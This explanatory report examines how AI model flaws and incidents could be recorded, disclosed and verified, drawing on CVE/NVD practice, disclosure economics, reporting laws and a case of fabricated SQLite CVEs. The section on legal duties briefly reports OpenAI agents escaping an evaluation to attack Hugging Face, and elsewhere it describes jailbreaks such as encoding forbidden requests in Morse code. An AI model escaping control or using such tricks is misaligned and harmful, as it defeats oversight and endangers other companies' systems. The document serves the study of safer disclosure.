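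(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, this gives (0.0596 ± 0.0317) ÷ 1.0192, or 2.7% to 9.0%. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The failure rate also helps the developer decide how many checks to run. If the true rate is 5%, a developer who asks the question 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no wrong dose.

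Testing a fix takes more work. Suppose the developer updates the model and the researcher now finds 4 wrong doses in 200 trials. The rate has apparently fallen from 5% to 2%, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the update had changed nothing. The researcher would need nearly 600 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 5% to 2%.

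The interval applies only to this question under these settings. Parents word their questions in many ways, so asking 20 versions of the question ten times each would be more informative. However, answers to the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, so the simple formula would make the result look more certain than it is.

Most records of AI failures still lack the detail needed to repeat the failure. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents in July 2026 and marked only three as containing reproducible incidents.

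### Proposed fields and weakness lists

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes an AI counterpart to the NVD, with 15 fields per record. Many resemble those in a software record, such as the affected products, type of weakness, severity and status. Others describe the model, the root cause and ways to reduce the risk.

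None of the 15 fields is for the number of trials or the failure rate. The sample record describes an attack that works out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It covers services from both Google and Amazon and gives the version as "2017", so a reader couldn't use it to check whether either company's current service has the flaw. The missing fields would be fairly easy to add, and FLARE-AI's form already has room for a success rate.

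Fazelnia and colleagues also propose an AI version of the CWE with four classes of weakness:

- Checks that let malicious data into the system
- Poor filtering of noisy or altered data
- Learning methods that specially made inputs can mislead
- Weak or missing privacy safeguards

These classes could help engineers choose a defence, but they mostly describe missing protections, and nearly every model could belong to at least one of them. NVIDIA has a similar complaint about records that merely restate known attacks. The wrong doses don't clearly fit any of the four classes. The existing CWE offers a more gradual approach. Security teams already use it, and its entry for prompt injection sits under an older one for command injection.

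Bieringer and colleagues developed their own scheme through calls with 12 experts. It describes vulnerabilities and incidents in separate records and can link one incident to several vulnerabilities. They found that different users of the scheme picked out similar topics, while automatic labelling with a model such as ChatGPT was of limited use. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. Separate databases are therefore more likely to describe AI security incidents in the same way, but the scheme doesn't settle what to do about failures without an attacker.

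### Severity scores

Fazelnia and colleagues argue that the standard severity score misses indirect harm, such as worse decisions, and goes out of date as a model changes. They suggest recalculating scores when a model's behaviour shifts and adding measures such as how easily the model can be misled by altered inputs. They concede that constant monitoring would be costly and that nobody has a reliable way to compare such measures across industries.

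A vulnerability's severity is hard to score because it depends on the data as well as the attack. The sample record rates an attack on training data 9.0 out of 10 because the attack exposes confidential information, but the training data it lists is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The same attack on a hospital's model could reveal who had been a patient.

For the wrong doses, a more useful severity rating would probably rate frequency and harm separately. If 10,000 parents a month asked the tested question, a 5% failure rate would mean about 500 wrong doses a month, with a confidence interval of roughly 270 to 900. A doctor could judge how dangerous each wrong dose was. Most outside researchers couldn't calculate the number of wrong doses, because they don't know how many people ask the question.

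### Collecting reports before agreeing on a definition

AVID has responded to the dispute by keeping every new submission as a report. Majumdar says AVID wants to work with practitioners and researchers on a standard definition before it adds more vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, it has a working definition and keeps its older vulnerability records, with a note that they date from when the database had a wider scope.

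This choice seems sensible, because a well-documented test is useful whatever people later call the failure. But nobody groups the reports. A developer who reads the 15 encoding tests of Kimi-K2 has to work out how many flaws they represent, and two developers who reach different answers have no common name for what they are discussing. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. AI researchers have the same problem with transferable flaws.

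AVID could give a group of related reports a provisional name without deciding whether they describe a vulnerability, then merge or split the groups as evidence from fixes came in. CVE already lets authorities merge and split numbers in this way. But this would work only if the original reports included the model's version, the settings and the number of trials, because the hosted model that the finder tested may no longer exist when the evidence arrives.

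## Does publishing flaws help defenders or attackers more?

A record that lets a developer reproduce a flaw usually lets an attacker reproduce it too. This hardly matters when the flaw is that the pharmacy chatbot gives wrong doses, because no attacker is involved. But if a record included the prompt that makes the chatbot reveal other customers' prescriptions, any reader could repeat the leak until the developer fixed the flaw.

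Supporters of publication argue that attackers may already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy only keeps users uninformed. They add that publication puts pressure on the developer to fix the flaw, lets people stop using the product and brings in more people who might find a fix. Critics answer that many would-be attackers can follow instructions but couldn't find the flaw themselves. Publishing before there is a fix gives these attackers time to exploit the flaw, and sometimes no fix ever comes.

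AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would mass-produce fake text. OpenAI described the delay as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed full access to such models to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, a master's student who helped to replicate GPT-2, pointed out that software bugs often stay secret for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that lessons about software bugs might not apply to AI.

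### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know without publication. Publishing makes little difference to an expert who would soon have made the discovery alone, or to someone who can't use it. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, who can apply a discovery but couldn't make it themselves. Ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with very little skill.

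How much publishing a flaw helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about it, how many more people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software bugs do well on most of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Publishing flaws helps defenders much less when the flaws are in locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

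Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI were more like the locks. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software bugs does.

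Their conclusion is about research that people could misuse, such as a new text generator, not reports of flaws in existing products. A flaw in a hosted chatbot may even be easier to deal with than a software bug, because the developer can change the model for every customer at once, whereas the owner of each React website had to install the patch. An open-weight model is more like the locks, because its developer can release a corrected version but can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. In both cases, the developer first needs a repair that works.

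### The economics of disclosure

Economists have mostly studied how long a vendor should have before a bug becomes public. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets this period and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can get the patch released sooner by shortening the period. In the model, extra time didn't always produce a better patch.

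Arora and other colleagues then tested whether real vendors respond to disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and compared how quickly vendors patched bugs before and after disclosure. If a bug had no patch yet, disclosure raised the chance that the vendor would release one at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. The effect is large, but the study was observational, and finders may have been more willing to publish bugs that were easy to fix. The data also come from a time when automatic software updates were far less common.

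Neither result means that immediate publication is best. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who must put effort into finding unknown bugs, and users who must decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, the vendor discloses a bug by releasing the update. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown bugs takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, disclosure gives the hacker a bug they would probably never have found.

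### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations interact. Suppose that harm accrues at a constant rate while attackers know of an unfixed flaw. Attackers find the flaw unaided at a rate of λ per month, and it stays secret for *T* months, after which the developer fixes it.

The chance that attackers still don't know after *t* months is e^(−λ*t*). Adding this up over the whole period gives the average time they remain ignorant, (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ. The rest of the period is harmful:

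Expected harmful months = *T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ

If λ is 0.1, attackers take ten months on average to find the flaw, and 12 months of secrecy lead to about 5 harmful months. If the flaw is published immediately, attackers know about it from the first day, so every month until the fix is harmful. Immediate publication is therefore better than 12 months of secrecy only if it leads to a fix within about 5 months.

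The comparison changes if the developer is told about the flaw privately. If the developer then fixes it in 3 months, the expected harm is about 0.4 months. Immediate publication would do less harm only if it led to a fix in less than about 12 days.

The results depend heavily on how easily attackers find the flaw:

| Average time for attackers to find the flaw | Fix after 3 months of secrecy | Fix after 6 months | Fix after 12 months |
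|---|---|---|---|
| 100 months (λ = 0.01) | 0.04 harmful months | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 months (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 months (λ = 0.5) | 1.4 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

Each figure also shows how quickly immediate publication would have to bring a fix to do less harm. The harm rises faster than the delay. In the middle row, doubling the secrecy from 3 months to 6 more than triples the harm. This is a good reason for a deadline even when private notice is the right first step.

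As a rough guide, if publication shortened a 12-month repair by the factor estimated in 2010, the fix would take about 5 months, and publication would do about as well as a year of secrecy. It would still do much worse than private notice to a developer that needs 3 months. But a developer may need only 3 months because it knows that the finder will eventually publish.

Nobody knows λ for most model flaws. Anyone with an account can try prompts on a hosted model, so attackers probably rediscover simple jailbreaks quickly. They would take longer to find a flaw that researchers discovered by examining a model's internals. Longpre and colleagues observe that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, partly because the proper reporting channels are hard to find. Keeping those jailbreaks out of a database protects very little.

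The model overstates the case for publication in one respect, because it treats a month in which one attacker knows of the flaw as just as harmful as a month in which everyone does. But it also leaves out the benefit that people can protect themselves once a flaw is published.

### When no fix exists

In the simple model, publishing a flaw that has no fix always causes more harm than keeping it secret. Over two years, with λ at 0.1, immediate publication leads to 24 harmful months and complete secrecy to about 15. The difference of about nine months can't grow much, because secrecy delays attackers by at most ten months on average, however long it lasts.

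Users can reverse the result by taking precautions. The pharmacy could turn the chatbot off, or stop it from seeing prescriptions until the customer has logged in. If publication led enough businesses to take such steps, the harm per month would fall. In the two-year example, publication does better once precautions prevent more than about 38% of the harm. Preventing that much is plausible for a flaw that a few large customers can work around, but much less plausible for one that exposes millions of people who never read security notices.

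The attackers' side of the model doesn't apply to the wrong doses, because parents receive them whether or not anyone has published the flaw. The harm continues every month until the flaw is fixed. If news of the flaw led 30% of parents to check the bottle instead, the harm over a year would equal that of 8.4 months without the news. A warning could do some damage if it drove parents to a worse source of advice, but secrecy would not reduce the harm from the flaw itself. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for failures that occur without an attacker, which CVE leaves out.

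### How often attackers use published bugs

The evidence on what attackers do with public information is better for software than for AI models. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined two lists of bugs found with AI assistance. Of the 1,061 bugs, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks. This is close to the overall figure for the first half of 2026, when the number of newly exploited bugs was 1.4% of the number of newly published ones.

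These are ordinary software bugs that AI helped to find, not flaws in AI models, so they can't be used to estimate how often people exploit jailbreaks. The total of 14 is also likely to rise, because attackers often start using a bug months after it is published. Garrity says it is too early for firm conclusions. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited bugs, though his finding that people have overhyped the danger of AI-found bugs doesn't obviously benefit the company.

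The low percentage suggests that most published bugs don't lead to known attacks. It doesn't show that publication is safe, because many of the bugs had fixes and nobody compared them with similar bugs that stayed secret. Published CVEs rose 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited bugs rose only 10%. Attackers targeted about 200 bugs within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier periods, so they haven't so far kept up with the growing supply.

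For bugs that attackers do use, the timing varies enormously. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the interval between publication and the first evidence of an attack for 495 exploited bugs:

| First evidence of an attack | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

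Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median time to attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports this as half of all flaws coming under attack within 80 days, but most flaws are never known to have been used in an attack.

In nearly a quarter of the cases in the table, attackers were using the bug by the day it was published, so secrecy had already failed. Many of the attacks that began more than a year after publication probably succeeded because people hadn't installed an available fix.

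Even a willing vendor can take a long time to deliver a fix. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long public fixes to the Linux kernel took to reach Android phones. The median delay was 21.5 days for the shared versions of Android's kernel and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure rests on only eight cases. Attackers can study the public fix throughout that time. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight AI model faces the same delay, unlike one that uses a hosted model.

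Finding bugs faster also doesn't get them fixed faster. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software bugs with AI, and listed 1,611 in a public ledger with a 90-day disclosure deadline. By 21 July 2026, according to Garrity (2026), only 27 had patches. The ledger may be out of date, since he also counted 126 findings with published CVE records, which usually accompany a fix. But a large backlog would extend a planned 3 months of secrecy to closer to 12 months, and the illustration shows how harmful that could be.

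### How well repairs to models hold

Coordinated disclosure depends on a date when the developer can say that the flaw is fixed, but for a flaw in a model there may be no such date. According to *FORGE* (2026), defects such as social bias are spread across a model's weights, so the model behaves badly with certain prompts and normally with most others. Established methods for editing a model work best when engineers can replace a wrong fact with a right one, and a biased way of describing people contains nothing as definite to replace.

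Partial repairs can still be worthwhile. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a small add-on that a developer could distribute without retraining the whole model. On a set of difficult prompts, it cut the rate of toxic output from Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, from 92.5% to 18.3%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, falling from 45.7% to 45.1%. Users would benefit greatly, but attackers could still exploit the remaining 18.3%.

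A repair may also fail when someone rewords the prompt, or make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar. A developer who retests only the prompt in the original report would miss both problems. *PatchBench* (2026) tests for them by trying the repaired model on variants of the original prompt, such as a paraphrase or a translation, and on harmless prompts that resemble it. Its 400 cases are all failures that the model in question actually produced, and people checked each one by hand.

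Changes to the software and instructions around a model have similar side effects. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested automatic repairs to AI agents and found fix rates of 57–59%, with regression rates (how often a repair broke something that had worked) of 14–19%. Repairs that only reworded the agent's instructions fixed about as many problems as changes to its code, but their regression rate was 9 percentage points higher. The tests measured how well agents did their tasks, so safety repairs might behave differently. Even so, a developer who responds to a report by adding a sentence to the hidden instructions should check what else changed.

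Later versions of a model can undo earlier progress. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared code written by successive models and found that in some families the gap between working code and secure code widened in a middle version before narrowing again. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), resistance to attack rose markedly from one Claude model to the next, but most of that gain was lost in a minor update.

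A record of a model flaw should therefore include a history of retests, and full publication after a "fix" does more harm than it would for software. In the illustration, suppose that a repair after 3 months stops 80% of the harm. If the finder then publishes everything, the harm in the first year is equivalent to 2.2 harmful months. If the details stay secret for the rest of the year, it is equivalent to 1.3. But the details can't stay secret until the repair is perfect, because it might never be.

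### Transluce's two categories

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability, which normally goes to the developer first, if it meets three conditions. People must widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, malicious users must be able to cause concrete harm with it in the near term, and there must be a specific fix that the developer can feasibly make. The leak of prescriptions would probably qualify if the developer could block it by restricting the chatbot's access to the pharmacy's records.

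The 60-day limit on secrecy applies to systems already in public use, and Transluce can extend it if the developer agrees and is making a real effort to fix the flaw. In the illustration, a fix after two months of secrecy results in about 0.2 harmful months, so a shorter limit would help little unless attackers are likely to find the flaw very quickly.

Transluce calls most other bad behaviour "behavioural flaws", a category that would probably include the wrong doses. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws and whether to publish them.

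Under the third condition, a jailbreak that gives step-by-step help with a biological weapon doesn't meet the policy's definition of a security vulnerability if nobody knows how to fix it, even though it is about as serious as a flaw can be. Read literally, the policy puts such a jailbreak in the category with less predictable treatment. Transluce handles this with an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. The exception specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, so a dangerous flaw with no fix may remain partly secret.

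When Transluce tests a model with privileged access, it may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can override the policy. In that case, it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

### What a public record can omit

Researchers can release some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe list parts ranging from basic results to code and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each helps different people. A skilled attacker can often rebuild the code from a description, so withholding code mainly hinders less skilled attackers, who may be much more numerous.

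For the leak of prescriptions, a database could combine this idea with Transluce's exceptions as follows:

| Detail | Who needs it | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The products affected and the kind of harm | Customers, the pharmacy and other developers | Publish after a short private warning |
| The failure rate and the developer's response | Buyers and regulators | Publish, and update after each retest |
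| The general technique | Other developers | Publish once affected developers have had time to act |
| The exact prompts and any attack code | Developers and people checking the fix | Share privately, and publish some after the repair has held |
| Other customers' prescriptions | Nobody outside the pharmacy | Remove |

Transluce may withhold some attack prompts after publication, so that it can check whether the developer has fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the published examples. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public. For a few subjects, such as chemical weapons and child sexual abuse material, it may withhold specific details indefinitely.

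Withholding details may work better for hosted models than for software. The React team withheld technical detail, but anyone could compare the old code with the new, and a working attack was circulating about 30 hours later. Outsiders can't see what a developer has changed inside a hosted model, so the repair reveals less. But describing a jailbreak can give away almost the whole attack. A reader who learns that a model obeys forbidden requests in Morse code doesn't need the original prompt. The public record of such a flaw might have to be limited to the fact that an encoding trick works, without naming the encoding until developers have had a chance to block it.

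Each detail left out also makes the record harder to check. Without the prompts, other researchers can't repeat the test, and a developer can dismiss the result as a fluke. The database could give the full record to a coordinator or an independent panel, which would rerun the test and publish whether it got a similar failure rate.

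## Would the records be complete, accurate and maintained?

A panel that reruns tests needs staff and money, and the people who maintain software vulnerability records are short of both. In July 2026 a batch of invented bugs entered the CVE list, three months after NIST stopped trying to analyse every record promptly. A global AI database would collect reports that are harder to check and in more languages, probably on a smaller budget.

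### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

A failure enters a press-based database only if somebody notices it, a journalist writes about it, and a contributor or editor finds the article. The losses at each step differ from country to country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in each of two countries:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
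| Share that somebody notices | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those in the news | 10% | 2% |
| Share of the articles that contributors find | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 40 | 2 |

The second country has a smaller press, and few contributors read its language, so it looks twenty times safer than the first even though its people suffered as many incidents. If an editor then searched its newspapers and found 80% of the articles about incidents, its count would rise from 2 to 8, and a chart would show incidents quadrupling.

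Atherton's search of the Balkan press had this kind of effect on the AI Incident Database, but it doesn't show how many incidents the database misses in countries where no editor has searched the newspapers.

People are also more likely to notice some kinds of harm than others. Someone who pays a scammer usually finds out, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that AI was involved, and so have nothing to tell a journalist. In the database's batch from May to July 2026, scams far outnumbered cases about jobs, prices and profiling. Scams may be more common, or only easier to notice.

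People still read the counts as measurements. McGregor calls his database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and notes that the Guardian relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The records are evidence that there are many such frauds, but not that fraud does more harm than biased hiring.

A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed could give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing. If two databases are compiled independently, the size of their overlap indicates how complete each one is. With *n*₁ incidents in the first, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*. If one had 300 incidents from a country, the other had 200, and they shared 60, the estimate would be 1,000, of which the two together contained 440. However, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely mainly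 on the news, so they tend to include and miss the same cases, which would probably make the estimate too low.

CVE counts have a similar weakness, because they partly measure how hard people are looking for vulnerabilities. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). Anthropic had announced a powerful bug-finding model in April, and the organisations' software hadn't become that much worse.

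Counts of the bugs that attackers use also differ between organisations. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives 283 that CISA had confirmed by the autumn, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) gives 1,363 that VulnCheck had added to its own catalogue. The three figures cover different periods and rest on different evidence. AI incidents have no common numbering system, so their counts are probably even less comparable.

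### Legal duties to report

A legal duty could bring in failures that no journalist hears about. Four recent laws impose one, the last of them on software in general:

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
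| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for an early warning | No routine publication, but manufacturers must inform affected users |

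The AI laws set a high threshold for reporting incidents. If the pharmacy chatbot gave a wrong dose that put one child in hospital, the EU AI Act might require a report, but only if the chatbot ran on one of the most capable models. California's law almost certainly wouldn't. Its definition of a reportable incident covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

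SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the law covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they escaped, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The statute covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception arguably does not apply here, since OpenAI presumably did not design its test to make agents attack another company. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a difficult standard to meet. The law can therefore exclude an attack on a real company because it did too little physical damage.

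The Cyber Resilience Act has a lower threshold, because manufacturers must report a vulnerability that attackers are using even if nobody has been hurt. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to an announcement by Scality (2026), a French storage company. If criminals were extracting prescriptions through a chatbot built into a product on sale in the EU, the manufacturer might have to report the vulnerability within a day, but it wouldn't have to report wrong doses that involved no attacker.

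McGregor observes that the EU AI Act and SB 53 cover only the most serious cases, and that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale doesn't yet exist. Even if every company complied, the reports would mostly stay with the authorities. An open database could use the annual summaries to check whether it had missed a whole class of serious incident, although the anonymous totals wouldn't show which cases to add.

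### Fifty-four invented bugs

A complete database is of little use if its records are false. In late July 2026, somebody published 55 security advisories in a new GitHub repository, and some of them then received CVE records. Many concerned SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report for the security firm JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the advisories were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug but had unverified details.

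Berger checked six of the SQLite entries against the program's source code. One placed the bug at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was only 2,706 lines long. Two referred to functions that did not exist in the supposedly affected version. Another listed the bug as fixed in a later version, but the relevant file was identical in both versions. He also built the program and ran the attacks exactly as the advisories gave them. None caused a crash, and some weren't valid commands.

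The evidence is therefore strong that the bugs were false, but weaker that AI invented them, because Berger relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and such programs make mistakes. The advisories do resemble the work of a language model, which can produce a plausible function name without checking that the function exists.

The entries passed because nobody had to show that the bugs were real. Anyone can request a CVE number from MITRE through a public form, which Berger notes has no real identity check. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that authorities that assign CVE numbers to bugs in other people's code mostly work on the "honor system". They often lack the funding, software or access to reproduce a bug.

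MITRE could at least have asked SQLite's developers about the entries. Richard Hipp, who leads the project, learned of them from security analysts. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) complains that MITRE "takes a CVE from anybody at any time" but demands validation before it will remove one. When another forum member asked whether MITRE had contacted the project, as the rules for numbering authorities would require, Hipp said no.

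According to Berger, the NVD quickly flagged the false entries as critical, and CISA rated them critical in its analysis too. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave one invented bug the maximum severity score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. A reader who saw three organisations treat a bug as serious could easily have assumed that at least one had tested it.

Berger blames the NVD's loss of capacity since 2024, saying its experts used to validate incoming records. But a fully staffed NVD might have missed these too. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) lists four tasks analysts do for each record, and reproducing the bug isn't one of them.

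MITRE apparently rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp's complaint. That was fairly quick, but several outside analysts had already done the checking without pay. The rejection may also have removed the one real bug along with the invented ones.

False entries can spread further than intended. Companies use software that automatically opens a repair job for any critical CVE, and Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to the job might "repair" code that was never broken. AVID also copies CVE records. An AI database that imports records automatically should import rejections too, or it could keep the record of an invented bug after MITRE has withdrawn it.

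### Checking reports about models

Simple checks would have stopped most of these entries, and each has a counterpart for the pharmacy's chatbot:

| Check | What it would have shown about the SQLite entries | Counterpart for the wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer | Hipp's team knew of no such bugs | Give the developer a session number to find in its logs |
| Look up the details | Some of the functions and line numbers did not exist | Confirm that the model version was in service on that date |
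| Run the demonstration | Nothing crashed | Ask the question again, many times |
| Look at the source | A new repository with 55 advisories in a few days | Look for bulk reports from one new account |

The second check is easy for software, because a program can confirm in seconds whether a line of code exists. A fake report about a model contains much less that anyone can look up, and its author only has to write a believable conversation.

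Repeating the question is the best check, but it takes many attempts. Suppose a report claims that the chatbot gives the adult dose in 5% of conversations. If the claim were true, a checker who asked 60 times would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of never seeing the adult dose. Sixty correct answers would be fairly good evidence against the report. For a claimed rate of 1%, the checker would need about 300 attempts to reach the same confidence.

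A batch of 55 reports with a claimed rate of 5% would need 3,300 answers. A pharmacist who took a minute to judge each answer would need 55 hours, whereas an AI model could write the false reports in minutes. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes the CVE process as running on trust that no one is checking. An AI database that ran on the same trust would be easier to fill with false reports.

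AI can also do some of the checking. Hipp reports that SUSE, another company that sells Linux, ran many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as fabricated. This worked because Claude could compare the claims with public code. There is no comparable public source for checking a transcript from a private chatbot.

Strict entry rules would also exclude honest people. A ban on new accounts, for example, would exclude a parent who had found one wrong dose and never reported anything before. A database could instead publish such a report as unverified, keep it out of automatic feeds, and add a "reproduced" label if an independent test confirmed it. If the test didn't confirm it, the label should be "not reproduced" rather than "false", because the developer may have changed the model since the report.

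A database of AI vulnerabilities that forwarded many false reports would give developers who are already sceptical of outside reports a good excuse to ignore it. The maintainer of curl, a free tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team, according to Clubic.

Honest reports can contain unreliable judgements too. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had two specialists separately score each bug in a random sample, using the standard severity score. They gave the same set of answers for only 8 of 69 bugs, or 12%. A pair who differed on a single question counted as disagreeing, so their final scores may often have been close. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check their work. But the questions for software bugs are well defined, and people would probably disagree more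 about the severity of bad medical advice.

### Keeping up with the volume

Experts badly underestimated how many software vulnerabilities would be recorded in 2026. About 48,000 were recorded in 2025. For 2026, an association of security response teams forecast 50,000 and Gamblin forecast about 70,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

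VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching for bugs with AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which runs the best-known programme of this kind, with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many researchers and companies now use such tools, so no single laboratory could slow the flow of reports by withholding its own.

The NVD was falling behind long before this surge. NIST relies on a contractor for almost all the analysis. A larger company bought that contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible to renew, and NIST's managers knew of the problem by July 2022. The contract still lapsed in February 2024 without a replacement. NIST signed a new one in May, but did not have a fully trained team until November. CISA had meanwhile stopped its funding, which in the 2023 financial year was nearly $3.8 million, about half of the NVD's total.

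NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do so, it would have had to process about 6,200 records a month, but it never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The inspector general's staff found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database. They also found that CISA had started a similar service with the same contractor, and that the two agencies had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

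NIST accepted all the recommendations, though it argued that the evaluation had left out important context. NIST says it analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. In April 2026 it stopped trying to clear the backlog in order and moved the older records, about 29,000 according to NDTV, into a category called "Not Scheduled". This was probably unavoidable. Google counted 10,740 new vulnerabilities in August 2026, more than twice as many as NIST had processed in any month up to the end of 2025.

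The inspector general's office surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter about the backlog, and 75% said they now relied less on the NVD. The signatories were probably more dissatisfied than most users, but 80% of respondents also agreed that the NVD offers data they can't get elsewhere.

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports criticism of the programme as a "single point of failure". A year after the extension, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told Infosecurity Magazine that "funding has never been an issue", but declined to give specifics. Her assurance would be easier to accept if CISA published the length and value of the contract.

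CISA has since set out a framework for what it calls the "Quality Era" of CVE. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, says the framework aims to improve data as volumes rise. It has no deadlines, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether CISA is late.

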